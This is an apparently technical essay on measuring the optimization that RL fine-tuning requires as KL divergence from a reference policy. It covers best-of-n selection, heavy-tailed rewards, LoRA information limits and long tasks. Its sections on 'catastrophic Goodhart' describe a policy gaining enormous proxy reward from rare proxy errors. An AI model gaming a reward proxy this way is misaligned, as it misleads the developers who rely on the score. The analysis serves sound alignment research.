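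Song and Zhu found a closer match on two deliberately small tasks with graded rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds to choose the next safety test or the next step in a physics problem. The ideal reweighting formula predicted the changes in its choices fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. But to predict the size of the changes, they had to fit a scale factor for each task, because the model had changed as if the penalty were three to three and a half times its nominal weight. They attribute this to stopping training early, and with heavier penalties the factor was close to 1.

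The derivation allows a policy to be any distribution over complete answers, but a given type of model may be unable to represent the one it selects. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policies in the example choose each token based only on the one before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. As Dymetman lowered the penalty weight, the best policy that training found became more repetitive. At a weight of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at 0.1 it put 97% on one of them.

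If the reference makes all 27 sequences equally likely, the formula gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for a 100% success rate, because a third of the sequences pass. To pass every time, a policy that sees only the previous token must let the middle token determine the other two, so it can produce at most three sequences. The smallest divergence for such a policy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, twice what the formula gives. Dymetman adds that a more expressive model, which could represent the ideal policy, also collapsed when trained from the start with a very small penalty, but collapsed much less when training began from a solution found with a moderate penalty.

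Restricting the definition to policies that a particular architecture can represent would therefore give a larger number, which nobody could calculate for a real language model. Allowing every distribution over answers gives a lower limit that holds for all architectures, and the required optimization then depends only on the task and the reference. However, a given model may be unable to avoid some of the divergence beyond this minimum.

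### When the minimum exists

If the reference already meets the threshold, the minimum is zero and the reference attains it. If the base rate is above zero and the threshold is between the base rate and 100%, the minimum is positive and finite, and exactly one policy attains it.

At a threshold of 100%, the minimum is log(1/p₀), and only the filtered policy, which discards every wrong answer, attains it. But the log-odds of certain success are infinite, so training with a penalty approaches this policy only as the penalty weight goes to zero. A language model that gives every token some probability can't reach it either. Dymetman points out that training the model to minimize its divergence from the filtered policy doesn't solve this problem. With the arguments in the usual order, that divergence is infinite for any model that ever fails, so it is the same for a model that fails often as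 for one that hardly ever does.

If p₀ = 0, every policy that ever succeeds has infinite divergence, so there is no smallest change, even if another model can easily write a good solution.

### Replacing the pass rate with an average score

Many tasks have a score instead of a pass mark, such as the profit from a trade or a reward model's rating of an answer. For these tasks, one can require a certain average score and find the smallest divergence that achieves it. In well-behaved cases, the solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, with λ chosen so that the average equals the required score. The pass-or-fail solution is the special case where a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0.

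In the earlier example, three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, so the average utility is 2.33. The smallest change that raises the average to 3 gives the outcomes probabilities of about 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48, a divergence of only 0.12 bits from the default. The agent that always gets the middle outcome also averages 3, but its divergence is 1.58 bits.

Dymetman shows that this works for any bounded score. For each target between the reference's average and the highest possible score, exactly one policy reaches it with the least divergence, and higher targets need more divergence. There is usually no simple formula for the minimum divergence, so one has to compute it numerically. If the target equals the highest possible score, the minimum is finite only if the reference sometimes achieves that score.

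Scores without an upper limit need more care. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that reward models usually end in a layer whose output can be any number, so their scores are unbounded by construction. What matters then is how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference. If they become rare at least as quickly as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh proves that the average can rise by at most

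gain ≤ σ √( 2 · D(π‖π₀) )

Rearranging this limit on the gain turns it into a lower limit on the divergence, in nats:

D(π‖π₀) ≥ gain² / (2σ²)

Raising the average by one standard deviation thus takes at least half a nat, or 0.72 bits, and raising it by two takes at least four times as much. For exactly normal scores, the limit is also the minimum, because weighting by e^(λ × score) moves the whole bell curve up without changing its shape. Beating this limit requires a reference with more very high scores, and Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm is not enough.

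The limit can be far below the true minimum. Mroueh gives a similar limit for bounded scores, with the largest possible score in place of σ. For the mathematics problem, where the average rises by 0.89 and the largest score is 1, this limit implies a divergence of at least 0.40 nats, while the exact minimum is 3.82 nats.

### Why heavy tails remove the minimum

The lower limit fails when very high scores are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t eventually exceeds every exponentially shrinking function of t. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reference with a finite average, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small divergence. They also prove that when scores are light-tailed, the gain in average score must shrink to zero as the divergence does.

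Their proof for heavy tails chooses a high score t and makes scores above it more likely, leaving the proportions otherwise unchanged. This is a pass-or-fail change with t as the pass mark. Since these scores are all at least t, moving about 1/t of the probability onto them is enough to raise the average by 1. A higher t means moving less probability, but onto rarer scores.

We can see which effect is stronger by comparing two kinds of score that both average 1.5 under the reference, with a target average of 2.5. The first follows a power law, with no scores below 1 and a 1/t³ chance of a score above t. The second is exponential, with an e^(−t/1.5) chance of a score above t.

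| Scores made more likely | Power law: old and new probability | Divergence (bits) | Exponential: old and new probability | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 1 in 1,000 → 7.5% | 0.36 | 1 in 786 → 10.1% | 0.50 |
| Above 100 | 1 in a million → 0.67% | 0.076 | about 1 in 10²⁹ → 1% | 0.88 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion → 0.067% | 0.012 | about 1 in 10²⁹⁰ → 0.1% | 0.95 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it has risen. Under the power law, that logarithm grows only like log t while the new probability shrinks like 1/t, so the product goes to zero. Under the exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the shrinking probability, so the divergence approaches 0.96 bits. Aiming at ever rarer scores is a poor strategy in the exponential case. The best policy raises all the high scores gradually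 and takes 0.22 bits. Mroueh also gives a version of the lower limit for tails of this kind, which is close to that at 0.20 bits.

For the power law, no policy reaches the target average with the smallest possible divergence. A higher t always gives a smaller divergence, but zero is out of reach because only the reference has zero divergence. This is true of every target average, so an easy target and an extremely ambitious one both require arbitrarily little divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that the gain can even increase as the divergence falls. In their example, which has the same rate of decay as the power law here, they raise the chance of a score above t to 1/t^0.8 instead of 1/t. As t rises, the average then grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero.

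They extend the result to language models by making each complete text more or less likely based only on its score. By the same chain rule, this adds no divergence among texts with equal scores. The next-token probabilities can reproduce the new distribution exactly, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result and the score depends only on the finished text.

A policy of this kind may reach the target without achieving what the target was meant to ensure. In the last row of the table, the power-law policy behaves as before in 99.93% of attempts, and its average is higher because of rare scores of about 1,500. If the score is a proxy, those rare successes may be errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when proxy reward becomes enormous at almost no divergence but the true value of the policy's behaviour doesn't improve.

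The reward models they tested did not look heavy-tailed. When they scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of the two, the scores were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Making the chat model produce the best one in 1% of attempts would have taken 13.35 nats, because the model was so unlikely to write it, and would have raised the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. They couldn't search every possible sequence, and they expect that some future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

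A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores are bounded and a minimum exists. But if we cut the power law off at 10,000, the optimization required for an average of 2.5 is positive but at most about 0.012 bits. Raising the cutoff would make this number smaller still, so it depends more on the cutoff than on the task.

### Choosing a threshold

An average score gives a usable definition if the score has a meaningful maximum or light tails. For a heavy-tailed score, it is better to set a pass mark and require the policy to reach it in a given share of attempts. The pass-or-fail formula then applies whatever the tails, since it depends only on how often the reference reaches the mark. For example, the power-law scores above exceed 2.5 in 6.4% of attempts, so raising that share to 90% takes 3.11 bits. The exponential scores exceed 2.5 in 18.9% of attempts,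 so reaching 90% takes only 1.73 bits.

A pass mark discards information about how good or bad each result is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits are heavy-tailed and rare extremes matter a great deal. If its developers squeeze profits into a limited range, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A pass mark has the same fault. An agent that makes a small profit on 90% of its trades meets a 90% threshold even if the other 10% bankrupt its owner. The developers could add a condition to the success event, such as requiring a successful trade to also keep the possible loss below a set limit.

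## Bits of selection, bits of feedback and divergence

Raising the success rate on the mathematics problem from 1% to 90% takes a divergence of at least 5.51 bits. Developers could get the same success rate without training by drawing many answers from the reference policy and keeping a correct one. We can measure this selection in bits, based on the number of answers they choose from, but the result matches the divergence only if we count the bits in a particular way.

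### Best-of-n with a perfect checker

Suppose an error-free checker looks at n answers and keeps a right one if there is one. This fails only when all n answers are wrong, with probability 0.99ⁿ. At n = 229 the success rate is 89.99%, so reaching 90% takes 230 answers. The table gives three ways to count the bits, with the minimum for comparison.

| Count | Bits |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number of answers, log₂ n | 7.85 |
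| Standard formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n | 6.41 |
| Actual divergence from the reference policy | 5.52 |
| Minimum for a 90% success rate | 5.51 |

The last two rows differ only because n has to be a whole number, and 230 answers give a success rate of 90.09%. Drawing 229 answers some of the time and 230 the rest, in the right proportion, would give exactly 90% and 5.51 bits.

Suppose the developers keep the first right answer, or the first answer if none is right. Their choice depends only on the checker's verdicts, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones. D_right and D_wrong in the chain rule are therefore both zero, and the remaining term is the smallest divergence possible for the success rate that the selection achieves. This holds for any base success rate and any n. So for a pass-or-fail task, the fewest bits of selection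 equal the smallest divergence, as long as "bits of selection" means the divergence that the selection produces.

That divergence is at most the logarithm of n. Choosing from n answers can make any particular answer at most n times as likely, and the divergence averages the logarithms of such ratios. Here the right answers became only 90 times as likely, because 230 draws often include several right answers and the developers need just one. n also depends on how the developers check the answers. If they check them one at a time and stop at the first right one, they get the same policy from an average of 90 draws.

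### Why the standard formula is an upper bound

The standard formula for the divergence comes from ranking answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that the reference's answers are spread evenly over the ranks. The best of n draws has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

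This is exact only if the ranks are continuous and no two answers tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that many papers had treated the formula as always exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Always choosing the better output takes only 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the mathematics problem, the divergence cannot exceed 6.64 bits, and the formula exceeds that at n = 271.

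Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula never underestimates the divergence, and that it is nearly exact when n is small enough that drawing the same answer twice is unlikely. Language models rarely write the same long answer twice, but the proof does not cover pass-or-fail checkers, because it assumes that every answer has a different score and such a checker gives all right answers the same one. Mroueh extends the upper bound to tied scores. Mroueh's proof starts from a continuous variable, for which the formula is exact, and converts it into the actual scores. Merging many values into one can only lose information, so the divergence cannot rise.

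In the running example, the formula exceeds the actual divergence by 0.89 bits. If the developers broke ties among right answers, and among wrong ones, by taking the first in alphabetical order, almost no ties would remain and the formula would be nearly exact. The success rate would still be 90.09%, but the divergence would rise to about 6.41 bits, and nearly all of the increase would be slack caused by the alphabetical tie-breaking.

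Reward models seldom give two different texts exactly the same score, so the formula is probably a close approximation for them. The figures of about 6 and 10 nats in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton come from this formula.

### What a verdict can teach

The information that training receives is a different quantity again. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and it carries less when the result is easy to predict. The essay *bits per sample* gives the limit as the entropy of the success rate p:

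H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A verdict carries 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, but 0.081 bits at 1% and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. Seeing the correct answer provides log(1/p) bits at a success rate of p, which is 6.64 bits at 1% and grows as success becomes rarer. The 230 verdicts in the example together carry about 18.6 bits, over three times the divergence they produce.

Feedback can also be much smaller than the change it makes possible. For example, a 50-bit password might protect a channel that can carry a million bits. Someone who has to guess the password can expect to send less than a billionth of a bit. Once they learn it, they control all million bits. Similarly, a training method could respond to a single reward by permanently switching the model to French.

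*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives the one-bit limit for policy gradients, the family of training methods that includes GRPO. Each update multiplies a direction that would make the attempt more likely by a number for how much better than average the attempt scored. The direction depends only on the model and its attempt, so all the information about what the developers reward comes from the number, and an update cannot convey more than that number's entropy. In one experiment, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, this allows at most 320,000 bits. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The smallest standard adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model they used has about 3 million parameters, and Thinking Machines found that adapters this small learned as well as training the whole model. They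 caution that the limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as methods that also learn to predict the environment.

The limit applies to information about the reward, and a model can still store a lot of text from its own attempts. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Both raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. The model already got most of the sums right, so GRPO repeatedly rewarded the full text of those answers.

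Tan and colleagues also hid random two-digit codes in another training set. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes, while GRPO stored none. A reward can't teach a model an answer it hardly ever produces, and even for codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 attempts at each were correct.

### Learning to reason in 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extended the argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. In reinforcement learning, if a model makes k attempts at a problem, the rewards carry at most k bits, and the rest of what it sees is text it wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a worked solution without indicating which features matter, so it has to learn the useful and incidental features together. They therefore expected reinforcement learning to succeed with much smaller updates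 than supervised fine-tuning.

They tested this with TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one parameter. For each weight matrix, it takes the few directions in which the matrix acts most strongly and recombines them in fixed random ways. Training sets only how much of each recombination to add, and many matrices can share the same settings. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, with four attempts per problem and three passes through the data.

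| Trained parameters | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the average improvement from training the whole model.

The size of the first gain is uncertain. In a different training set-up, with a baseline taken from earlier work, Morris and colleagues report that the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training thirteen parameters raises that to only 91.8%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems before. All the tasks were mathematical. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning changes both the training method and the source of the solutions,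 because the model did not write the worked solutions used for fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might give different results.

The one-bit limit doesn't explain why 13 parameters are enough. Three passes with four attempts per problem produce 90,000 verdicts, so the limit allows hundreds of times more information than the update can hold. Morris and colleagues offer a better explanation: the model already has the knowledge it needs, and training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

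The size of the update isn't a divergence either. If the success rate on every problem rose from 76% to 91%, the required optimization would be 0.11 bits per answer, however many parameters the developers trained. A single parameter can affect every token the model writes, so a 16-bit update could produce a very large divergence. Update size is useful instead for bounding how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems, because an update of a few bytes leaves little room for memorizing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA for this purpose.

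### The cost of the search

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that moving from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Yet reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that reinforcement learning can do this because the few bits it provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of what next-word prediction teaches is irrelevant to it. The essay adds that reinforcement learning works only when the base model is already only a few bits away from success.

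For a task with no partial credit, the optimization required for a 100% success rate is log₂(1/p₀) bits. Blind sampling, which succeeds with probability p₀, takes 1/p₀ attempts on average to find one success, so each additional bit doubles the average number of attempts. At 6.64 bits the average is 100 attempts, and at 20 bits it is about a million.

This relationship fails when a task gives partial credit. For example, two locks each have a ten-digit code, and the reference policy enters digits at random. For either lock, a policy that opens it every time diverges from the reference by 33.2 bits. One lock reacts only to the complete code, so finding the code takes about 5 billion tries on average. The other clicks after each correct digit, so a searcher can find the digits in order, in about 55 tries on average and at most 100. The clicks provide more information per try, about half a bit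 at the start compared with a few billionths of a bit, but they don't change the divergence.

Pedro Ortega discusses the same difficulty in Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*. To sample from the ideal policy for a KL-penalized reward, one can draw answers from the reference and accept each with a probability that depends on its reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this means accepting every right answer and a small share of the wrong ones. If the penalty is light and good answers are very rare, the procedure may take impractically long to accept one.

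Ortega's remedy is to take small steps. The developers first use a heavy penalty, which makes acceptance easy, then fine-tune the model on the accepted answers and repeat with the new model. On the mathematics problem, going from 1% to 92% in one step takes about 92 draws for each accepted answer. Seven smaller steps, each multiplying the odds of success by 2.7, take about 14 draws in total to get one accepted answer in every round. As with other training in rounds, the single step and the seven smaller ones end at the same policy if every round reaches its ideal result.

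Fine-tuning in small steps requires some successes. With 1,000 accepted answers per round, the first round on the mathematics problem includes about 27 correct ones. If the reference solved the problem once in a million attempts, the expected number would be 0.003, and fine-tuning would almost certainly have no correct answers to learn from. A reward for partial progress could help, as the clicks do, but it is a proxy for success, and *bits per sample* notes that developers have so far found it hard to design useful rewards of this kind for language models.

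The compute needed to find a successful update also depends on the search method, even when the task and the possible updates stay the same. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) kept the TinyLoRA adapters but replaced GRPO with a search that tries different parameter values and uses only the number of problems the model solves with each setting. With up to four parameters, this search matched or beat GRPO using about 30% of the training compute. Most of its advantage was on Qwen models, and on the others the two methods performed about equally.

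The difference was larger for accuracy measured with the model always picking its most likely next token, an accuracy that GRPO cannot optimize directly. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search needed about 2,000 answers on average to pass the final accuracy that GRPO reached with 101,000.

Richer feedback can shorten the search too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small adapters to copy the token probabilities of models already trained with reinforcement learning. With just 100 problems, the adapters matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, but they relied on the search that reinforcement learning had already done.

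### A few lines of code

Suppose someone sends a remote server a short program that starts a superintelligence, which then reorganizes the world. If the program is 100 characters long, from an alphabet of 64 symbols, a reference policy that types at random would produce it with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. Sending it therefore takes 600 bits of optimization, which seems absurdly little for such a large effect.

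The objection arose in response to a theorem by John Wentworth, which shows that the divergence in the distant consequences of an agent's outputs cannot exceed the divergence in the outputs themselves, provided the rest of the world responds to the same outputs in the same way. If the sender's outputs diverge from the reference by 600 bits, any consequence they make certain must have had a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ under the reference.

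Wentworth accepts that the program counts as a fairly small amount of optimization, but replies that the sender needs more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal. If 1,024 equally likely versions of the program each pursued a different goal, sending a particular one would take 10 bits more than sending any one of them. Without those extra bits, the sender can steer the world only towards something the random typist was already about as likely to bring about.

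This reply seems right that the bits measure how precisely someone picks out a result, but accepting it means granting that they don't measure how much the result matters. If a reference policy would press a missile launch button half the time, pressing it every time takes only 1 bit, while typing one particular harmless sentence can take hundreds.

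## Chance, long tasks and many problems: what a policy can control

The pass-or-fail formula describes a policy that makes successful trajectories more likely and failed ones less likely. A policy can do this freely only if its actions alone determine whether it succeeds. When chance also affects the outcome, the formula can give a divergence far below what any policy needs to reach the success threshold.

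*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms, which pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The reference policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of attempts. A policy can reach 50.5% only by pulling the second arm every time. This doubles that arm's probability, which is a divergence of 1 bit from the reference policy. The formula gives 0.00007 bits because it considers only the change in the success rate.

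| Success threshold | Formula (bits) | Minimum for a policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| 50.5% | 0.00007 | 1 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | impossible |

The right calculation uses each arm's chance of paying out as its score and finds the smallest divergence that reaches the required average score. No mixture of the two arms averages more than 0.505, so no policy can reach a threshold of 51%.

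### Divergence in outcomes and divergence in actions

The formula measures how far the outcomes have to move, but a policy can move only its actions. Wentworth's theorem connects the two, because it limits the divergence in outcomes to the divergence in actions. The proof applies the chain rule twice to the joint distribution of actions and outcomes. Taking actions first gives

D(actions and outcomes) = D(actions)

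because, once the action is known, the outcome has the same distribution under both policies and adds nothing. Taking outcomes first gives

D(actions and outcomes) = D(outcomes) + average D(actions, given the outcome)

The last term cannot be negative, so D(actions) is at least D(outcomes). The same argument applies to each later step in a chain of consequences, so the divergence never increases with distance from the agent.

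By the theorem, the formula gives a lower limit on the optimization a pass-or-fail task requires in any environment. The required optimization exceeds this limit by the last term in the second equation, which is nearly the whole bit for the slot machines. A payout there is very weak evidence about which arm the reference policy pulled, whereas the new policy always pulls the second. The gap is zero only if the new policy has the same mix of actions as the reference policy when they succeed, and also when they fail.

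### Imitating successful attempts

Developers often improve a policy by collecting many attempts, keeping the successful ones and training the policy to imitate the actions in them. Russo calls this success conditioning. In each state s, the new policy takes action a as often as the reference took it in attempts that reached s and went on to succeed:

π₊(a | s) = P( action a | state s, success )

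The second arm produces 50.5% of the reference's payouts on the slot machines. The new policy therefore pulls that arm 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Although the saved attempts all succeeded, the policy trained on them still fails almost half the time because it imitates their actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". Each time the procedure is repeated, the odds of pulling the second arm are multiplied by about 1.02, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to reach the point where it pulls that arm 99% of the time.

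Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and that when it fails to help, this is because it hardly changes the policy. In every state, the relative improvement from changing the action there equals the size of the policy change, measured by chi-squared divergence. Both equal the variance in the actions' chances of success, divided by the square of their average. For the slot machines, all three are 0.0001. Developers can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the two policies, without running new attempts. This doesn't carry over directly to KL divergence, which is much smaller than chi-squared divergence when the new policy takes up actions that the reference rarely chose.

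Chance also affects the choice of a pass mark for tasks with graded scores. Another of Russo's examples has 100 arms. One reliably scores around 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. A fairly high pass mark helps, because the reliable arm exceeds it far more often than the rest. If the pass mark is too high, a task defined by it would require optimization towards the volatile arms, and imitating the successes would push the average score below the reference's.

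### Why the formula works for text

When a language model writes an answer, each action only adds a token to the text. The environment therefore introduces no randomness, and the model can produce the distribution the formula describes. For the mathematics problem, success conditioning gives the filtered policy, which discards every wrong answer.

This depends on the checker as well as the model. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of correct solutions at random, so the reference passes in 0.95% of attempts. To pass in 90%, a model has to be correct in 94.7%, which takes 6.00 bits. Applying the formula to the pass rates gives only 5.58 bits, and it gives a finite answer even for a pass rate of 96%, which no model can reach. The same problem arises with a coding agent that runs unreliable tests or searches a changing website. For these agents the formula gives only a lower limit, even though every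 action they take is a piece of text.

### Adding up the steps of a long task

In a long task, chance can affect what happens after every action. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a family of methods that make a trajectory more likely the more reward it earns. When this reweighting is applied to whole trajectories, it also changes the environment's probabilities, as if the agent could make lucky outcomes more likely by accepting a penalty.

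The resulting policies take excessive risks. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 3, and another earns 10 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. Reweighting trajectories replaces the average reward with the logarithm of the average of e^reward. This is 5.4 for the gamble and 3 for the safe action, so the gamble looks better.

Levine's remedy is to hold the environment fixed and let only the policy change. The environment's probabilities then cancel out of the ratio between the two policies' trajectories, and the divergence becomes a sum over steps:

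D(π‖π₀) = Σₜ average of D( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) )

The average at each step is over the states the new policy reaches, so a large change of behaviour in a state it never visits adds nothing.

One can find the smallest divergence for a pass-or-fail task by working backwards from the end, with a method close to Levine's. Success has value λ and failure has value 0. The value of an action is the plain average of the values of the states it may lead to. The value of a state is the logarithm of the average of e^(action value), weighted by how often the reference takes each action. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each action by e^(action value − state value). Raising λ raises the success rate, so one adjusts λ until the success rate equals the threshold.

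### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right. The reference policy gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and whether a step goes right depends only on the policy's action. The reference therefore completes the whole task in 0.08% of attempts. Guaranteeing success takes log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, at each step and 10.3 bits in total. A task with 200 such steps would take 103 bits, although no single step is hard.

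For a threshold below 100%, the answer depends on whether the policy can remember how earlier steps went.

| Success threshold | With memory (bits) | Without memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10.3 | 10.3 |

The first column of results comes from the usual formula. The policy that attains it gets the first step right 85% of the time. As long as it makes no mistakes, its success rate rises with each step and reaches 99.97% on the last. After a mistake it goes back to 70%, because the attempt has already failed and any further change would be wasted.

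A policy without memory can't do this. To complete half its attempts, it has to get each step right 96.6% of the time, including the steps that follow a mistake. The difference disappears when the policy must complete every attempt, because then it makes no mistakes to remember.

The policy with the smaller divergence is a strange model of competence, because it makes no effort once an attempt has failed. For a 50% threshold, this reduces the divergence by 2.7 bits. If the later steps have value of their own, such as leaving a machine in a safe state, the success event should include them.

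### Which policies to allow

A figure for required optimization is therefore incomplete without the set of policies over which the minimum is taken. Levine notes that the same mathematics can handle policies that see only part of the state, or that belong to a particular family, such as those a certain neural network can represent. Restricting the set can raise the minimum but not lower it, and may leave no policy that reaches the threshold.

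Dymetman compares several policies for a task with five possible answers, three of them right. The reference policy succeeds half the time. One policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in the same proportions as the reference. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of attempts. If a network could represent only these two policies, a 95% success threshold would require the second, which diverges from the reference by 1.77 bits. With every policy allowed, 0.71 bits would be enough.

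The definition should always exclude control over luck, since no agent has it. The policy's memory and observations should match the conditions the agent will work under. It is better to leave out the limits of a particular network, so that the figure holds for every architecture.

### Many problems at once

Developers usually train a model on thousands of problems and set a target for the average success rate. The model doesn't control which problem it gets, so the choice of problem is another source of luck.

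Suppose two problems are equally common, and the reference solves the first in 80% of attempts and the second in 1%. Its average success rate is 40.5%. Putting that average into the formula with a target of 90% gives 0.78 bits. But the reweighting behind this figure raises the share of attempts on the easy problem from 50% to 91%, so most of the improvement would come from getting the easy problem more often.

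The correct minimum holds each problem's share at 50% and averages the two divergences. At the best allocation, one more percentage point of success must cost the same on either problem, since otherwise the policy could save divergence by doing slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. The cost of an extra point depends only on how far the log-odds have moved, so the best policy moves the log-odds of both problems by the same amount:

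log( qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ) ) = log( pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ) + λ

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new success rates on problem i. An average success rate of 90% requires λ = 5.99 with natural logarithms.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old success rate | 80% | 1% | 40.5% |
| New success rate | 99.9% | 80.1% | 90% |
| Divergence (bits) | 0.32 | 4.60 | 2.46 |

The true minimum is therefore about three times the pooled figure. Requiring 90% on each problem separately would take slightly more, 2.78 bits on average, because the policy could no longer fall short of 90% on the hard problem and compensate on the easy one, where raising the success rate takes less divergence. If the reference never solves some of the problems, the policy's success rate on them stays at zero at any finite divergence, and its success rate on the others must be high enough to bring the average up to the threshold.

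Ideal training with one KL penalty weight β moves every problem's log-odds by 1/β, so it attains this minimum. That is no longer true if the reward is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* derives the effective penalty weight for that case:

β / ( k(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ )

where q is the new success rate on the problem. The penalty is lighter on problems that the model still mostly fails, so their log-odds move further. This would be wasteful if the target were the average success rate on single attempts.

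Pooling can also cause errors in training. Some methods subtract a baseline from the reward, and with pass-or-fail rewards the ideal baseline depends on the success rate. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that this must be the success rate on each prompt under the policy that generated the answers. An average over all prompts generally gives the wrong baseline.

Common training algorithms also divide their effort unevenly across problems. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that GRPO in effect weights each problem by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate. That gives the easy problem above a weight of 0.40 and the hard one 0.10. The paper tested alternatives on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using arithmetic puzzles that the model initially solved about 2.5% of the time. GRPO and a version that weighted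 all problems equally both reached about 74%, while two versions that gave more weight to hard problems reached about 80%. In two other experiments, where the models began with success rates of 30% to 40%, the weighting made no meaningful difference. The paper compared success rates, not divergences, so it doesn't show whether the better weightings came closer to the minimum.

### What the policy has to know

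An agent that faces varying situations also has to tell them apart. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day. An agent that can't see the weather succeeds at most half the time, however far its policy diverges from the reference.

Mutual information, written I(S;A), measures how much the agent's action A depends on the situation S. It is the average drop in uncertainty about the action when one learns the situation. To succeed on 99% of days, the agent needs at least 0.92 bits of mutual information between its actions and the weather. At that success rate, an observer could infer the weather from the agent's action with 99% accuracy, which would be impossible with less mutual information.

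If the reference policy ignores the situation, this information is part of the divergence:

average D( π(·|s) ‖ π₀ ) = I(S;A) + D( π̄ ‖ π₀ )

where π̄ is how often the new policy takes each action overall. Suppose the reference picks one of the three actions at random. Succeeding on 99% of days then takes at least 1.49 bits. Of these, 0.95 are mutual information with the weather, and the other 0.54 come mostly from no longer staying at home. The equation doesn't apply to a reference that already looks outside. If that reference chooses correctly on 99% of days, the required optimization is zero, although its actions carry just as much information about the weather.

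A related result in control theory concerns entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a system is. To remove more entropy than the best controller that can't observe the system, a controller needs at least one bit of mutual information with the system's starting state for each extra bit it removes. This result doesn't help with the umbrella example, because an agent that always stays at home makes the outcome perfectly predictable without looking outside, so a useful bound here has to take account of the goal.

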